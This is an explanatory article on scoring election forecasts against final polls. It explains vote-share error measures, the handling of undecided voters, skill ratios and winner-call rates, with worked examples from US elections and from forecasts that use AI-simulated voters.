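# Election forecasts against final polls: vote-share error, winner calls and what a few races can show

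## What is compared when a forecast is set against the final polls?

An election forecast is a prediction of an election's result, issued before anyone has counted the votes. Political scientists, statisticians, news organisations and gamblers have made such forecasts for decades, and some companies and researchers now make them by using AI systems to simulate voters. A common way to judge a forecast is to check whether it came closer to the result than the final polls, which are the last ones published before election day. This test needs a forecast, a poll figure and a vote count for each race. Polls and forecasts each come in several varieties, and many pollsters deny that a poll is a forecast at all.

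### Polls and their margin of error

A pollster asks a sample of the public about their vote. Most questionnaires ask how people would vote "if the election were held today", according to *Polling Accuracy*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research. Others ask how people plan to vote. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, race and education.

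Many people who answer election polls will not vote, so pollsters usually also have to estimate who will. *Lies, Damn Lies, and Pre-Election Polling* (Walsh, Dolfin and DiNardo, 2008) expresses the quantity a pollster needs as a sum over the electorate, Y = Σ PᵢXᵢ, where Xᵢ is 1 if person i prefers the candidate and 0 if not, and Pᵢ is the probability that person i votes. A good sample can reveal the preferences, but the probabilities have to come from a model of turnout, called a likely-voter model. Asking people whether they will vote is of limited help because respondents are bad at predicting their own behaviour and tend to report aspirations, as Dimock (2026) points out in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*.

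A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error, which comes from chance in who ends up in the sample. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p back a candidate, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). With p at one half and 1,067 respondents, the margin is 3 percentage points. If the pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 3 points of the figure they would get by interviewing everyone. Weighting makes the true margin somewhat larger, and not every pollster allows for that.

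This margin applies to one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is roughly twice as large, since a sample with too many of one side's supporters will generally have too few of the other's. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a Republican leading by 5 points in a poll with a 3-point margin. Allowing only for sampling error, the Republican could be anywhere from 1 point behind to 11 points ahead.

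Other errors fall outside the stated margin. Supporters of one party may be less willing to answer, or the turnout model may misjudge who will vote. The analyst G. Elliott Morris blames turnout models for most of the polling miss in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Morris (2026) reports in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that polls in the last three weeks had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, which they were on course to win by about 14. Voters can also change their minds after the last interview, which is how the British firm Survation (2025) explains the miss in its final telephone poll of the 2024 general election. No simple formula covers these errors, but AAPOR's rule of thumb is that the real potential for error is about twice the reported margin. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, an analysis on Morris's website of 10,443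 US polls since 1998, found a similar ratio.

### Polling averages

A polling average combines several recent polls of one race into a single figure, which reduces sampling error. The state presidential polls that Walsh and colleagues studied had about 700 respondents on average, which implies a sampling margin of error of 3.7 points. Pooling ten independent polls of that size would reduce the margin to about 1.2 points. Averaging also cancels some of the mistakes that differ from firm to firm, but it doesn't remove a mistake that every firm makes. If all ten polls overstate a candidate's support by 2 points because they misjudge turnout in the same way, their average will also be 2 points too high.

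Publishers average polls in different ways. Silver Bulletin, forecaster Nate Silver's site, corrects for "house effects", the persistent tendency of a firm's polls to favour one side compared with other firms' polls of the same race. If a firm's polls usually run 3 points more Democratic than the rest, the site shifts them back by part of that gap, or by nearly all of it if the firm has polled a lot. Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company, lists the other common adjustments, such as giving more weight to newer and larger polls, and argues that a simple average does better.

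Two careful people can choose different "final polls" for the same race. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) uses averages from three publishers to review the 2026 results. That same month, *Newsweek* ranked five polling organisations on their own last surveys in six close Senate races (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). An average is likely to be closer to the result than a typical single poll, so beating one firm's last survey is usually an easier test for a forecaster than beating an average.

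### The forecasts on the other side

Poll-based models start from the same surveys but also account for how opinion moves during a campaign and how polls go wrong, including the tendency of errors in similar states to be in the same direction. They produce a range of possible results with probabilities.

Models built on "fundamentals" rely on political and economic conditions. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) summarises research finding that a US president's party does better when the economy is growing strongly, when the president is popular and when the party is not seeking a third term in a row. Many forecasters combine fundamentals with polls. Silver Bulletin's model for the 2026 midterms gave roughly equal weight to the two, and one version also gave expert ratings a smaller role.

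In a betting market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a candidate wins. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance that the candidate will win.

Expectation surveys ask people what they think will happen. The respondents may be political scientists, who estimate vote shares, or ordinary citizens, who say which candidate they expect to win, regardless of whom they support.

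Some newer forecasts use AI-simulated voters. A researcher instructs a language model to answer as a person with a given age, education, home state and so on, repeats this for many invented people and tallies the answers like survey responses. Dimock, quoted in Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026), calls the results polls that "don't actually survey humans". Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried the method on the 2026 midterms in *Polling Without People*. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that, across opinion surveys generally, simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

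These methods produce different kinds of number, and readers often confuse the two main ones. A poll gives shares of the vote, while a market price is a probability of winning. Gelman and colleagues point out that a 60% share of the vote is a landslide, while a 60% chance of winning means the race is close to a tie. On 1 September 2020, the model published by *The Economist* gave Joe Biden 54% of the vote for the top two candidates and, from the same calculation, an 87% chance of winning the presidency. Comparing a market price with a polling average therefore requires converting one into the other or reducing both to a predicted winner.

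### Is a poll a forecast?

Many pollsters say it is unfair to judge a poll against an election that had not yet happened, because a poll is a snapshot of opinion on the days of the interviews. AAPOR's guide calls polls "estimates, not forecasts". According to an explainer on This Is Tucson, the Associated Press similarly says that polls are not designed to tell anyone who is likely to win. The New Statesman reported that a House of Lords committee criticised the British media in 2018 for wrongly implying that polls predict results.

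In *A poll is a snapshot, not a forecast* (Good Authority, 2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman replied to two forecasters who had combined polls for Chile's 2013 presidential election and saw themselves as competing with pollsters to get the numbers right. Gelman distinguishes a poll, which is a snapshot that may be good or bad, from a forecast, which somebody makes by combining snapshots with other information. He argues that the forecaster is using the polls rather than competing with them. But if a pollster publishes something and calls it a forecast, Gelman considers it fair to treat it as one.

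Meyer (1990), *Polling as Political Science and Polling as Journalism*, a presidential address to AAPOR, had already rejected the snapshot defence. Meyer argued that it "is futile" for journalists to deny that their polls are predictions, because polls get their credibility from their ability to predict elections. For decades, Gallup and Harris had shared out the undecided respondents in their final figures for two-candidate races, so that the figures added up to 100 and readers could compare them with the result. Meyer worried that newspapers were abandoning this practice, because a poll that leaves 10% undecided can be 10 points out and still have "all the possibilities covered".

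Walsh and colleagues know of no research design that could show a poll to be wrong if it is only a snapshot of opinion on a given day, because nobody can observe the state of opinion on that day. That may be slightly too strong, since a pollster can partly check a claim of late movement by asking respondents after the vote whether they switched. This follow-up still misses the people who never answered the first time. Elections remain the only occasion on which an official count of actual choices follows soon after the survey.

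Walsh and colleagues also ask, following the survey researcher Irving Crespi, why anyone should believe polls about anything else if polls on the eve of an election cannot approximate its result. AAPOR rejects this inference, citing studies in which polls on issues were accurate while election polls missed. Its position is reasonable, since a survey of what all adults think about a policy needs no turnout model. Crespi's argument is a better reason to test pollsters on elections than to judge all their other surveys by the results.

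Much of the disagreement goes away once the date of the poll is fixed. Gelman and colleagues note that in the summer of 1988 an informed observer could already expect the polls to move towards George H. W. Bush. A forecaster who beat the July polls that year had therefore beaten figures that did not estimate the November vote. But voters have only days to change their minds after the final polls, and a poll of likely voters already includes a prediction of who will turn out. Pollsters also treat final polls as predictions after the election. AAPOR convened task forces after the 2016, 2020 and 2024 elections to compare the polls with the results. It is fair to score final polls as forecasts, as long as the scorer says how undecided voters were counted.

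### Points of error and winners called

Published comparisons mostly use two measures, how many percentage points the forecast or poll missed by and whether the candidate it had in front won. An invented race between two candidates, Ames and Bell, shows how these measures can give conflicting results.

| | Ames | Bell | Miss in Ames's share | Winner called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final polling average | 51% | 49% | 2 points | No |
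| Forecast | 44% | 56% | 5 points | Yes |
| Result | 49% | 51% | | |

The polling average was much nearer to the result and named the wrong winner. The forecaster expected a rout that never came, and can truthfully advertise having called a race that the polls got wrong. (Anyone who measures the gap between the candidates instead of Ames's share will report misses of 4 and 10 points, twice as large, for the same two performances.)

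A polling average can pick the right winner and still miss the margin. In the 2026 Georgia governor's race, the final RealClearPolling average had the right candidate ahead but substantially understated the margin. The average for the Texas governor's race was wrong on both measures, since it had the Republican Greg Abbott ahead and the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists both races, based on the partial count available on the afternoon after the vote.

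### Why the final polls are the usual rival

Final polls are public, so readers can use them to check a forecaster's claims. They are harder to beat than summer polls because most of the campaign is over by then and fewer voters are undecided. With almost no effort, anyone can copy the last polling average and have a forecast of every well-polled race by the evening before the election. An elaborate model or paid service that does no better than this has added no accuracy, though it may still be worth having if it arrived months earlier or gave sensible probabilities.

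Forecasters copy the polls, at least in part. On the day of the 2026 midterms, the poll-based models and the betting markets showed a Democratic win in the House as nearly certain. Fisher (2026) observed in *US midterms 2026* that all these predictions rested directly or indirectly on opinion polls and their past errors. However good it is, a late forecast of this sort will land near the polling average in most races, and it can beat the average only in races where the two differ.

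Dates matter for the same reason. A forecaster who finished in September lacks two months of news that the early November polls reflect, while a trader on election morning has read every final poll before betting. To avoid such a mismatch, the survey firm Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares AI-simulated voters in 14 races with polling averages from the same date.

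## How is an error in vote-share points calculated?

An error in points is the predicted figure minus the official one. If the final polling average puts a candidate on 52% and the candidate gets 49%, the error is +3. Analysts combine the errors from several races in one of three ways. Let eᵢ be the error in race i and n the number of races:

- Bias = (1/n) Σ eᵢ
- Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|
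- Root-mean-square error (RMSE) = √[(1/n) Σ eᵢ²]

Bias averages the errors with their plus and minus signs, so misses in opposite directions cancel out. MAE averages the errors without their signs. RMSE squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large misses extra weight. A forecaster who misses four races by 2 points each has an MAE and an RMSE of 2. Another who gets three races exactly right and misses the fourth by 8 points also has an MAE of 2, but an RMSE of 4.

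*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), the report of AAPOR's task force, gives all three measures. National presidential polls in 2008 missed the margin by 2.2 points on average with a bias of only −0.1, so the misses fell about equally on both sides. In 2024 the average miss was 2.6 points and the bias was +2.5, because almost every poll overstated the Democrat. State presidential polls that year had an MAE of 3.0 and an RMSE of 4.2. One New Hampshire poll missed the margin by 25.6 points. If all 291 state polls counted equally, it would account for about 3% of the total absolute error and about 13% of the total squared error.

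### Mosteller's measures

The usual ways of scoring a poll date from the US presidential election of 1948, when the Gallup, Roper and Crossley polls all wrongly had Thomas Dewey beating Harry Truman. The Social Science Research Council set up a committee to assess the polls, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller wrote its chapter on measuring the error. He proposed eight measures but gave no formulas for them, according to *A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy* (Martin, Traugott and Kennedy, 2005). *Measuring Polling Bias in 2008* (Kline and Stout, 2009) later wrote them all out in one notation. The eight include the error in the leading candidate's share, the largest error for any candidate and the error in electoral votes.

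Two of the eight are still in regular use. With Pⱼ for candidate j's share in the poll, Vⱼ for the share of the vote and k candidates:

- Measure 3 = (1/k) Σ |Pⱼ − Vⱼ|, the average miss per candidate
- Measure 5 = |(P₁ − P₂) − (V₁ − V₂)|, the miss in the margin between the top two

Measure 3 averages the errors for the candidates in one race. A published mean absolute error (MAE) may be the average of either measure 3 or measure 5 over many races, and headlines often omit which one was used.

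The rounded 1948 figures in Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* show how much measures 3 and 5 can differ. Gallup had Truman on 44%, Dewey on 50% and others on 6%, but Truman won 50%, Dewey 45% and others 5%. The errors are 6, 5 and 1 points, so measure 3, their average, is 4 points. Gallup had Dewey ahead by 6 points and he lost by 5, so measure 5, the error in the margin, is 11 points. For Roper, measure 3 is 8 points and measure 5 is 20.

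In a race with two candidates and no undecided respondents, measure 5 is exactly twice measure 3. According to Martin and colleagues, the pollster Warren Mitofsky preferred measure 5 because it stays comparable when the number of candidates changes and because the margin is what the media report. But it gives no information about candidates below second place, whether they take 2% of the vote or 20%, as Evans (2015) points out in *Evolving approaches to election forecasting*.

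### One race, many errors

Suppose a final poll has Ames on 46%, Bell on 44%, a minor candidate on 4% and 6% undecided. Ames then wins by 50–47–3.

| Method | Poll | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames's raw share | 46 | 50 | 4.00 |
| Average over the top two, raw | 46–44 | 50–47 | 3.50 |
| Average over all three, raw | 46–44–4 | 50–47–3 | 2.67 |
| Average over all three, undecided shared out in proportion | 48.9–46.8–4.3 | 50–47–3 | 0.84 |
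| Average over all three, undecided split evenly between the top two | 49–47–4 | 50–47–3 | 0.67 |
| Raw margin | +2 | +3 | 1.00 |
| Two-party share | 51.1 | 51.5 | 0.44 |

So the same poll is off by either 4 points or less than half a point, depending on the calculation. Most of the difference comes from undecided voters. A raw poll share is a percentage of all respondents, including those with no preference, while an official share is a percentage of votes cast. Unless the analyst adjusts for this, a poll with many undecided respondents will appear to underestimate nearly every candidate.

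Martin and colleagues list four ways to handle undecided respondents, taken from Mitofsky. The analyst can allocate them in proportion to the candidates' support, split them evenly between the two main parties, give them all to the challenger if there is an incumbent, or drop them and recalculate the percentages. Dropping them gives the same shares as allocating them in proportion. The best evidence for the proportional method comes from survey experiments, in which offering a "no opinion" option changed how many people chose it but not the balance among the other answers.

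The case for giving undecided voters to the challenger rests on old American polls. Polling Report counted 127 cases in which most undecided voters went to the challenger and 28 in which they did not. If Ames were the incumbent, this rule would turn the poll into 46–50–4, which is 7 points off on the margin and puts the wrong candidate ahead. An analyst who picks the rule after seeing the result can therefore make the poll look good or bad.

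Comparing a poll with a forecast raises another problem, because forecasts usually add up to 100% and polls often don't. Somebody could copy this poll, divide each share by 0.94 to remove undecided voters, and publish the result as a forecast. Its error would be 0.84 points, against 2.67 for the poll. The scorer therefore has to put the shares on the same basis before comparing them. Hill's *Forecast Error* does this for the 2020 presidential election by converting the vote predictions and the result to two-party shares.

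Kline and Stout argue for using the raw margin instead, because rescaling can hide a real error. They were looking for the "Bradley effect", in which some white voters conceal from pollsters that they will vote against a Black candidate. In two of their invented races, 15% of voters are undecided in the poll, but two-thirds of them had favoured the Black candidate's opponent all along. The Black candidate trails 40–45 in the first poll and loses 42.5–57.5, and trails 25–60 in the second and loses 27.5–72.5. The poll's raw margin is off by 10 points in both races. The error in two-party share is 4.6 points in the close race and 1.9 in the lopsided one, although the same number of people hid their preference.

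That is a good reason to use raw margins when studying what undecided voters do. But the raw margin shrinks as the undecided group grows. In an example from Martin and colleagues, a poll has the candidates at 30–20 with half the sample undecided, and the election ends 60–40. The poll has the balance between the candidates exactly right, but its margin is 10 points when the actual margin is 20. For comparing a forecast with polls, two-party shares are usually the safer choice, with the raw margin reported as well if many respondents were undecided.

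### The log-odds measure

Martin and colleagues designed their own measure, A, so that the size of the undecided group would not affect it. It compares the ratio of the two main candidates' support in the poll with the same ratio in the result:

A = ln[(r/d) ÷ (R/D)]

Here r and d are the Republican and Democratic shares in the poll, R and D are their votes, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the poll and the election have the same ratio, A is zero. A positive value means the poll leaned Republican, and a negative one that it leaned Democratic. (The AAPOR task force signs its errors the other way round, with a plus for polls that overstated Democrats.)

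A worked example uses a poll of 900 people for the 2002 Alabama governor's race, with the Republican on 45%, the Democrat on 39% and 16% undecided. The ratio of Republican to Democratic support in the poll is 45/39, or 1.154. The Republican narrowly won the election, where the same ratio was 1.005. Dividing the poll ratio by the election ratio gives 1.148, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.138.

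The measure also has a test of whether chance could explain the miss. The variance of A is 1/(nrd), where n counts only the 756 respondents who chose one of the two candidates, and r and d are now shares of that group. The standard error is 0.073, so sampling error alone would keep A between −0.143 and +0.143 about 95% of the time. The Alabama poll's A falls just inside that range. The poll had the Republican 6 points ahead in a race that was nearly tied, but with a sample of that size, the bias is not statistically significant.

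A is −0.017 for the race between Ames and Bell, with Ames in the Republican's place. Few readers could say whether that is large. Martin and colleagues convert A into points with the formula 100 × eᴬ/(1 + eᴬ) − 50, which assumes a tied election. By this formula, the poll was 0.4 points too low for Ames, and the Alabama poll was 3.4 points too high for the Republican.

A also ignores undecided voters, so a poll with many of them can still score well. American Research Group's *2016 US Presidential Election Pollster Ratings* gives a perfect 0.00 to a Rasmussen poll that had Hillary Clinton ahead by 45–43, although 12% of the sample backed neither of the top two candidates and both finished about 3 points higher. Because A can be positive or negative, its average over many polls measures bias. To measure accuracy, an analyst must average its absolute value.

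Martin and colleagues ranked 19 final polls from the 2000 presidential election by each method. A and measure 5, the margin, put them in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97 between the rankings. Measure 3 agreed less well, at 0.81 with A and 0.77 with measure 5. A covers only two parties, so *A new multinomial accuracy measure for polling bias* (Evans and Arzheimer, 2013) extended it to elections with more. Most published comparisons between forecasts and polls still use points.

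### The error of an average and the average error

Suppose one poll shows a candidate ahead by 1 point, another poll of the same race shows the same candidate ahead by 7, and the candidate wins by 4. Each poll missed the margin by 3 points, so the average error is 3 points. Averaging the two polls first gives a 4-point lead, which has an error of 0.

An average can never do worse than its members do on average. For k polls of one race with errors e₁ to eₖ,

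|(1/k) Σ eⱼ| ≤ (1/k) Σ |eⱼ|

Positive and negative errors can cancel if they are averaged before taking the absolute value, but not if the absolute value of each error is taken first. The two results are equal only when no two polls err in opposite directions, so averaging the polls does not reduce the error in a year when every firm leans the same way.

The 2020 presidential election came fairly close to that. Panagopoulos (2021), in *Accuracy and Bias in the 2020 U.S. General Election Polls*, scored 14 final national polls, which missed Joe Biden's winning margin by 3.79 points on average. The average of the polls had Biden ahead by 7.6 points, 3.1 more than his actual margin of 4.5. Averaging the polls reduced the error only slightly because just three of the 14 understated Biden's lead.

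A forecaster who missed that margin by 3.4 points would have been more accurate than the typical poll but less accurate than the average of the same 14 polls. A fair comparison therefore reports the error of the polling average as well as the average error of single polls. For several races, the scorer calculates the polling average's error in each race, then takes the MAE. *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, by Jennings and Wlezien, uses this method for national polls from 45 countries, scoring the average of the available polls instead of each poll separately.

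### Which polls, which candidates, which count

Pasek and colleagues count a poll as final if it finished interviewing in the last two weeks before the election. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* goes back three weeks, and Panagopoulos uses each firm's last poll from the final week, if the website RealClearPolitics listed it. For the national polls of 2020, Panagopoulos's rule gives an average margin error of 3.8 points. The original AAPOR task force report (2022), which used polls from the last two weeks, put it at 4.5. Pasek and colleagues got 4.1 for the same two weeks, but they used more polls and counted tracking polls and multiple estimates differently.

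In some years the cut-off hardly matters. The 2024 polls missed by 3.3 points over the last 14 days, 3.2 over the last seven and 3.3 over the last three. In 2000 the choice of polls mattered a good deal. Earlier AAPOR reports used only the last poll from a limited set of national pollsters and found a bias of 1.1 points towards the Republicans. Pasek and colleagues counted all national polls from the final two weeks and found a bias of 3.3 points.

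Averaging over polls also gives the most weight to the races polled most often. In 2024, seven swing states supplied 190 of the 291 state presidential polls, and those polls had an average error of 2.3 points. Polls in the 28 other states had an average error of 4.3 points. The average over all 291 polls was 3.0, but if each state counted once, it would be roughly 3.9, assuming the states within each group were about equally well polled. Forecasters normally issue one prediction per state, so comparing their MAE with the 3.0 would be unfair to them.

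Small parties pull an MAE down because there is little room for a large miss on a party with 3%. In the race between Ames and Bell, including the minor candidate lowers the raw average error from 3.50 to 2.67. Adding five more candidates with 0% in both the poll and the result would lower it to 1.0, even though no prediction had improved. Jennings and Wlezien report an average error of 2.1 points for all parties and 2.3 for those with more than a fifth of the vote. An average in points also doesn't reflect that a 2-point miss matters far more to a party that gets 4% than to one that gets 50%.

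A poll that offers only the two main candidates will overstate both if a third candidate takes votes. Pasek and colleagues therefore use the version of the question closest to the actual ballot. Rescaling to two-party shares usually helps, but it enlarges small errors where third candidates are strong. The error in the two-party share is usually about half the error in the margin. But if a poll has two candidates on 12% and 63% and they finish on 13% and 63%, the margin is off by 1 point and the two-party share by 1.1 points.

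Finally, the error depends on when it is calculated, because the vote count changes for weeks after an American election. Research World's *The US Pre-Election Polls* says early critics of the 2024 polls were using a national lead of at least four points for Donald Trump, which had shrunk to 1.6 as western states kept counting. A poll with Kamala Harris 1 point ahead would have been off by at least 5 points on the first count and 2.6 on the later one. 538's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* (2024) reduced this risk by scoring only states that had counted over 95% of the expected vote, which excluded Arizona. AAPOR advises waiting until the count is complete.

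### The skill ratio

An MAE on its own is hard to interpret, because some elections are easier to predict than others. The skill ratio divides the forecaster's error by that of the polls in the same races:

Skill = 1 − (forecast MAE ÷ poll MAE)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A forecast as accurate as the polls has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. If a forecaster misses by 3 points on average and the polls miss by 4, the skill is 0.25, because the forecaster's average error is a quarter smaller than the polls'. It takes a separate test to tell whether a gap of that size could be luck.

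Both MAEs must use the same unit. Hill applied the MAE formula to bookmakers' odds in 2020, treating Biden's win as a probability of 1, and got an average error of 33 points, compared with 2.9 for five national polls. Hill notes that this is not the standard way to judge odds. A skill ratio from those two numbers would be about −10, but it would be meaningless because it compares an error in probability with an error in vote share.

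The ratio also depends on which poll error is the denominator. The forecaster who missed Biden's margin by 3.4 points has a skill of +0.10 against the typical single poll and −0.10 against the average of the polls. When the polls are nearly perfect, the ratio exaggerates trivial differences. For example, a forecast that misses by 1 point when the polls miss by half a point has a skill of −1.

The treatment of undecided voters can give a copied poll a positive skill score. The person who copied the poll of Ames and Bell and divided by 0.94 has a skill of 0.69 on the average over raw shares and 0.13 on the margin. On two-party share the skill is 0, as it should be for a copied poll.

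## What does the share of winners called correctly measure?

The winner-call rate is the share of forecast races in which the forecaster's leading candidate won. Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024) use this measure in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* and call it the "success rate". Polls can be scored the same way, because a poll usually has a leader. The scorer first has to decide what counts as a call, and the rate depends heavily on how close the races are.

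### Ties, toss-ups and 51%

Some forecasts show a tie. The final RealClearPolitics average in 2024 had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on 48.5% each, according to *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025). One scoring method, described in the notes to FiveThirtyEight's *Pollster ratings*, gives a poll 1 for a right call, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 if it had candidates tied for the lead and one of them won. A coin flip would also average 0.5 in a two-way race.

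Race ratings more often raise the same problem of how to count a race with no favourite. Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates American elections, sorts races into Solid, Likely, Lean and Toss Up, and names no favourite in Toss Up races. Branstetter and colleagues treat a race without any polls as a 50–50 toss-up and count it as a failure. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (2018) counts races "missed or not called" together. Another option is to leave toss-ups out of the count.

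The winner-call rate depends on how toss-ups are counted. If a forecaster calls six races correctly and one wrongly and rates another three as toss-ups, the rate is 60% with toss-ups as failures, 75% with half credit and 86% with toss-ups left out. Leaving them out lets forecasters skip the races they find hardest. The remaining races are mostly easy. Cook's average Lean race ends with a two-party margin of 10.6 points, its average Likely race with 18.2 and its average Solid race with 36.8.

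Scorers usually treat any probability above 50% as a call, so a forecaster who gave the winner a 51% chance gets full credit and one who gave 49% gets none, although their forecasts were nearly the same. *Election forecasting*, an article about the 2024 presidential race, estimates that 10 points of win probability correspond to about 0.4 points of the national vote. The gap between 49% and 51% would then correspond to less than a tenth of a point. Nate Silver's final forecast that year was exactly 50–50, so it didn't count as a call for either candidate.

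The scorer also has to say which contest the call is about. In 2016 Hillary Clinton won the popular vote but lost the presidency, so a national poll with her ahead had the right winner for the popular vote but not for the presidency. For the 2020 election, Hill's article in Significance scores predictions of the popular vote and the Electoral College separately. For a legislature, the question may be who wins each seat, which party gets the most votes or which party gets a majority. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists final probabilities of a Democratic House majority from 84% to 98%. All those forecasters called the chamber correctly, but that doesn't show how well they did in the 435 districts.

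### From the size of the errors to the chance of a right call

Let m be the lead that a forecaster predicts, in points, and e the error in that lead. The actual margin is then m − e, so the predicted leader wins whenever e is smaller than m. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, whatever the size of the lead, then

P(leader wins) = Φ(m/σ)

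where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For such errors the MAE is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. An MAE of 4 points therefore implies a σ of about 5.

| MAE on the margin | Leader by 2 points wins | Leader by 5 points wins | Leader by 10 points wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 79% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 4 points | 66% | 84% | 98% |
| 6 points | 60% | 75% | 91% |

With an MAE of 4 points, about one in three candidates with a 2-point lead will lose, even if nothing unusual has gone wrong. Both the lead and the MAE must be in points of margin, so an MAE in vote share has to be doubled first, or leads will look much safer than they are.

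The formula fits real polls fairly well. In Silver Bulletin's database of polls since 1998, the average error on the margin is 5.9 points, which implies a σ of about 7.4 points. Using the midpoint of each range of leads, the formula predicts that polls will call the winner correctly 58% of the time for leads under 3 points (the actual rate was 56%), 73% for leads of 3 to 6 points (actual: almost 70%) and 86% for leads of 6 to 10 points (actual: 86%).

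This calculation can also forecast the presidency if it uses the vote share needed to win the Electoral College, which Gelman and colleagues assume was 51.7% of the two-party vote for Joe Biden in 2020. If his forecast share is 54% with a standard deviation of 2 points, his chance of winning is Φ((54 − 51.7)/2), or 87.5%, close to the 87% that *The Economist* published. Lowering his forecast share by half a point reduces that chance to 81.6%.

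The formula assumes that errors average zero, which may hold over many elections but often fails within one. In November 2026, national House polls understated the Democrats' lead by about 5 points, according to Morris. Suppose every state poll had the same 5-point bias, with a σ of 5 around it. A Republican with a 3-point lead would then win 34% of the time and a Democrat with the same lead 95% of the time, while the formula without bias gives 73% for both. Stevenson reported that Darline Graham Nordone, a Republican in the South Carolina Senate race, led the final average and lost.

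### Easy races and a baseline

Over a set of races, the expected winner-call rate is the average of Φ(m/σ), so it depends on the leads as well as the errors. A forecaster with an MAE of 4 who predicts ten races, each with a 2-point lead, has an expected rate of 66%. Adding 40 safe seats with 20-point leads raises it to 93%, although the forecaster is no more accurate. Halving the MAE to 2 would raise the rate from 66% to 79% in the ten close races, but only from 93% to 96% in all 50.

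Silver Bulletin found that American polls in the 2023–24 cycle had an average error of 4.5 points, the lowest in its records. Yet only 70% of the polls had the winner ahead, also a record low, compared with 78% over all cycles since 1998. For general-election presidential polls, the figure was 63%. These rates count polls instead of races. They were low partly because the polls shared a lean towards Harris, and partly because pollsters now concentrate on competitive states, where even a small error can put the wrong candidate ahead.

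A winner-call rate therefore needs a baseline, meaning the score a simple rule would get on the same races. One such rule is to pick the party that won last time. In the 2024 presidential election, this rule gets 45 of 51 races right (the 50 states and the District of Columbia), or 88%, because only six states changed hands: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. A forecaster who called 90% of the races correctly that year would have done only slightly better than the rule.

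The rule of picking the party that won last time can fail completely in another set of races. Stevenson reports that the six Senate contests Cook rated as toss-ups in 2026 were all for Republican-held seats, and that Democrats won all six. The rule would have called every race wrong, while always picking the Democrat would have called every race correctly. Beating the rule by six races to none would be weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since one correct guess about the national mood was enough to do it.

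### When errors and calls disagree

Two comparisons show how far vote-share error and the share of winners called correctly can diverge. In the *Fortune* article *The 2020 election's polling errors are eerily similar to four years ago*, Lambert (2020) scored FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the same 14 battleground states in 2016 and 2020.

The other comparison comes from *ElectionSim* (2024), a system of AI-simulated voters. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare two models on the 2024 presidential election, each with about 330,000 simulated voters modelled on real social-media users. In the original version, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes a vote for each person. SII-Decision-27B, built by Duan and colleagues, instead gives each person's probability of choosing Harris, and the average over a state's voters is her predicted two-party share. They ran their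 model well after the election, so this is a backtest.

| Forecast | Races | Winners called | Called by "party that won last time" | MAE on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, 2016 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 3.4 |
| FiveThirtyEight, 2020 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 4.1 |
| ElectionSim with GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | 51 | 46 | 45 | 6.1 |
| ElectionSim with SII-Decision-27B, 2024 | 51 | 47 | 45 | 13.0 |

(Duan and colleagues give errors in two-party share, 3.06 and 6.52 points. The table doubles them to make them errors in the margin.)

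FiveThirtyEight's errors grew between 2016 and 2020, but its wrong calls fell from five (Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) to two (Florida and North Carolina). Wisconsin shows how a forecast can have a larger error and still call the winner correctly. In 2016 the forecast there gave Clinton a lead of a little over 5 points and missed by 6.0, so the call was wrong. In 2020 it missed by 7.7 points, but it had given Biden a lead of 8.3, and he won by 0.6.

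The forecast was arguably worse in 2020 than in 2016, but Biden's larger leads hid this. Trump did better than FiveThirtyEight expected in all 14 states, so the errors did not cancel out. Lambert suggests that the backlash against pollsters was milder than in 2016 because the favourite won.

In the simulation, SII-Decision-27B called one more state correctly than GPT-4o-mini, although its average error in vote share was about twice as large. It put Harris on 60.3% in Wyoming, where she got 26.5%, so it missed her share by 33.9 points and called the wrong winner. In Alaska it put her on 12.6% when she got 43.2%, a miss of about 30 points, but it still called the state correctly because Trump won it. Without these two thinly sampled states, its average error in share would be about 5.5 points, still well above GPT-4o-mini's 3.06.

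In Wisconsin, both models missed Harris's share by 1.4 points. GPT-4o-mini predicted 51.0% and SII-Decision-27B predicted 48.2%, and she got 49.6%. But only SII-Decision-27B called the winner correctly.

The extra correct call is poor evidence that SII-Decision-27B is the better forecaster. In 38 of the 51 contests, the two-party margin was more than 10 points, and a model can get the vote share badly wrong there and still name the winner. Among the 15 states that ElectionSim treats as battlegrounds, SII-Decision-27B called 12 correctly and GPT-4o-mini called 11. Picking the party that won each state last time gets nine right. Intervals around the win rates are needed to judge whether a gap of one race could be luck.

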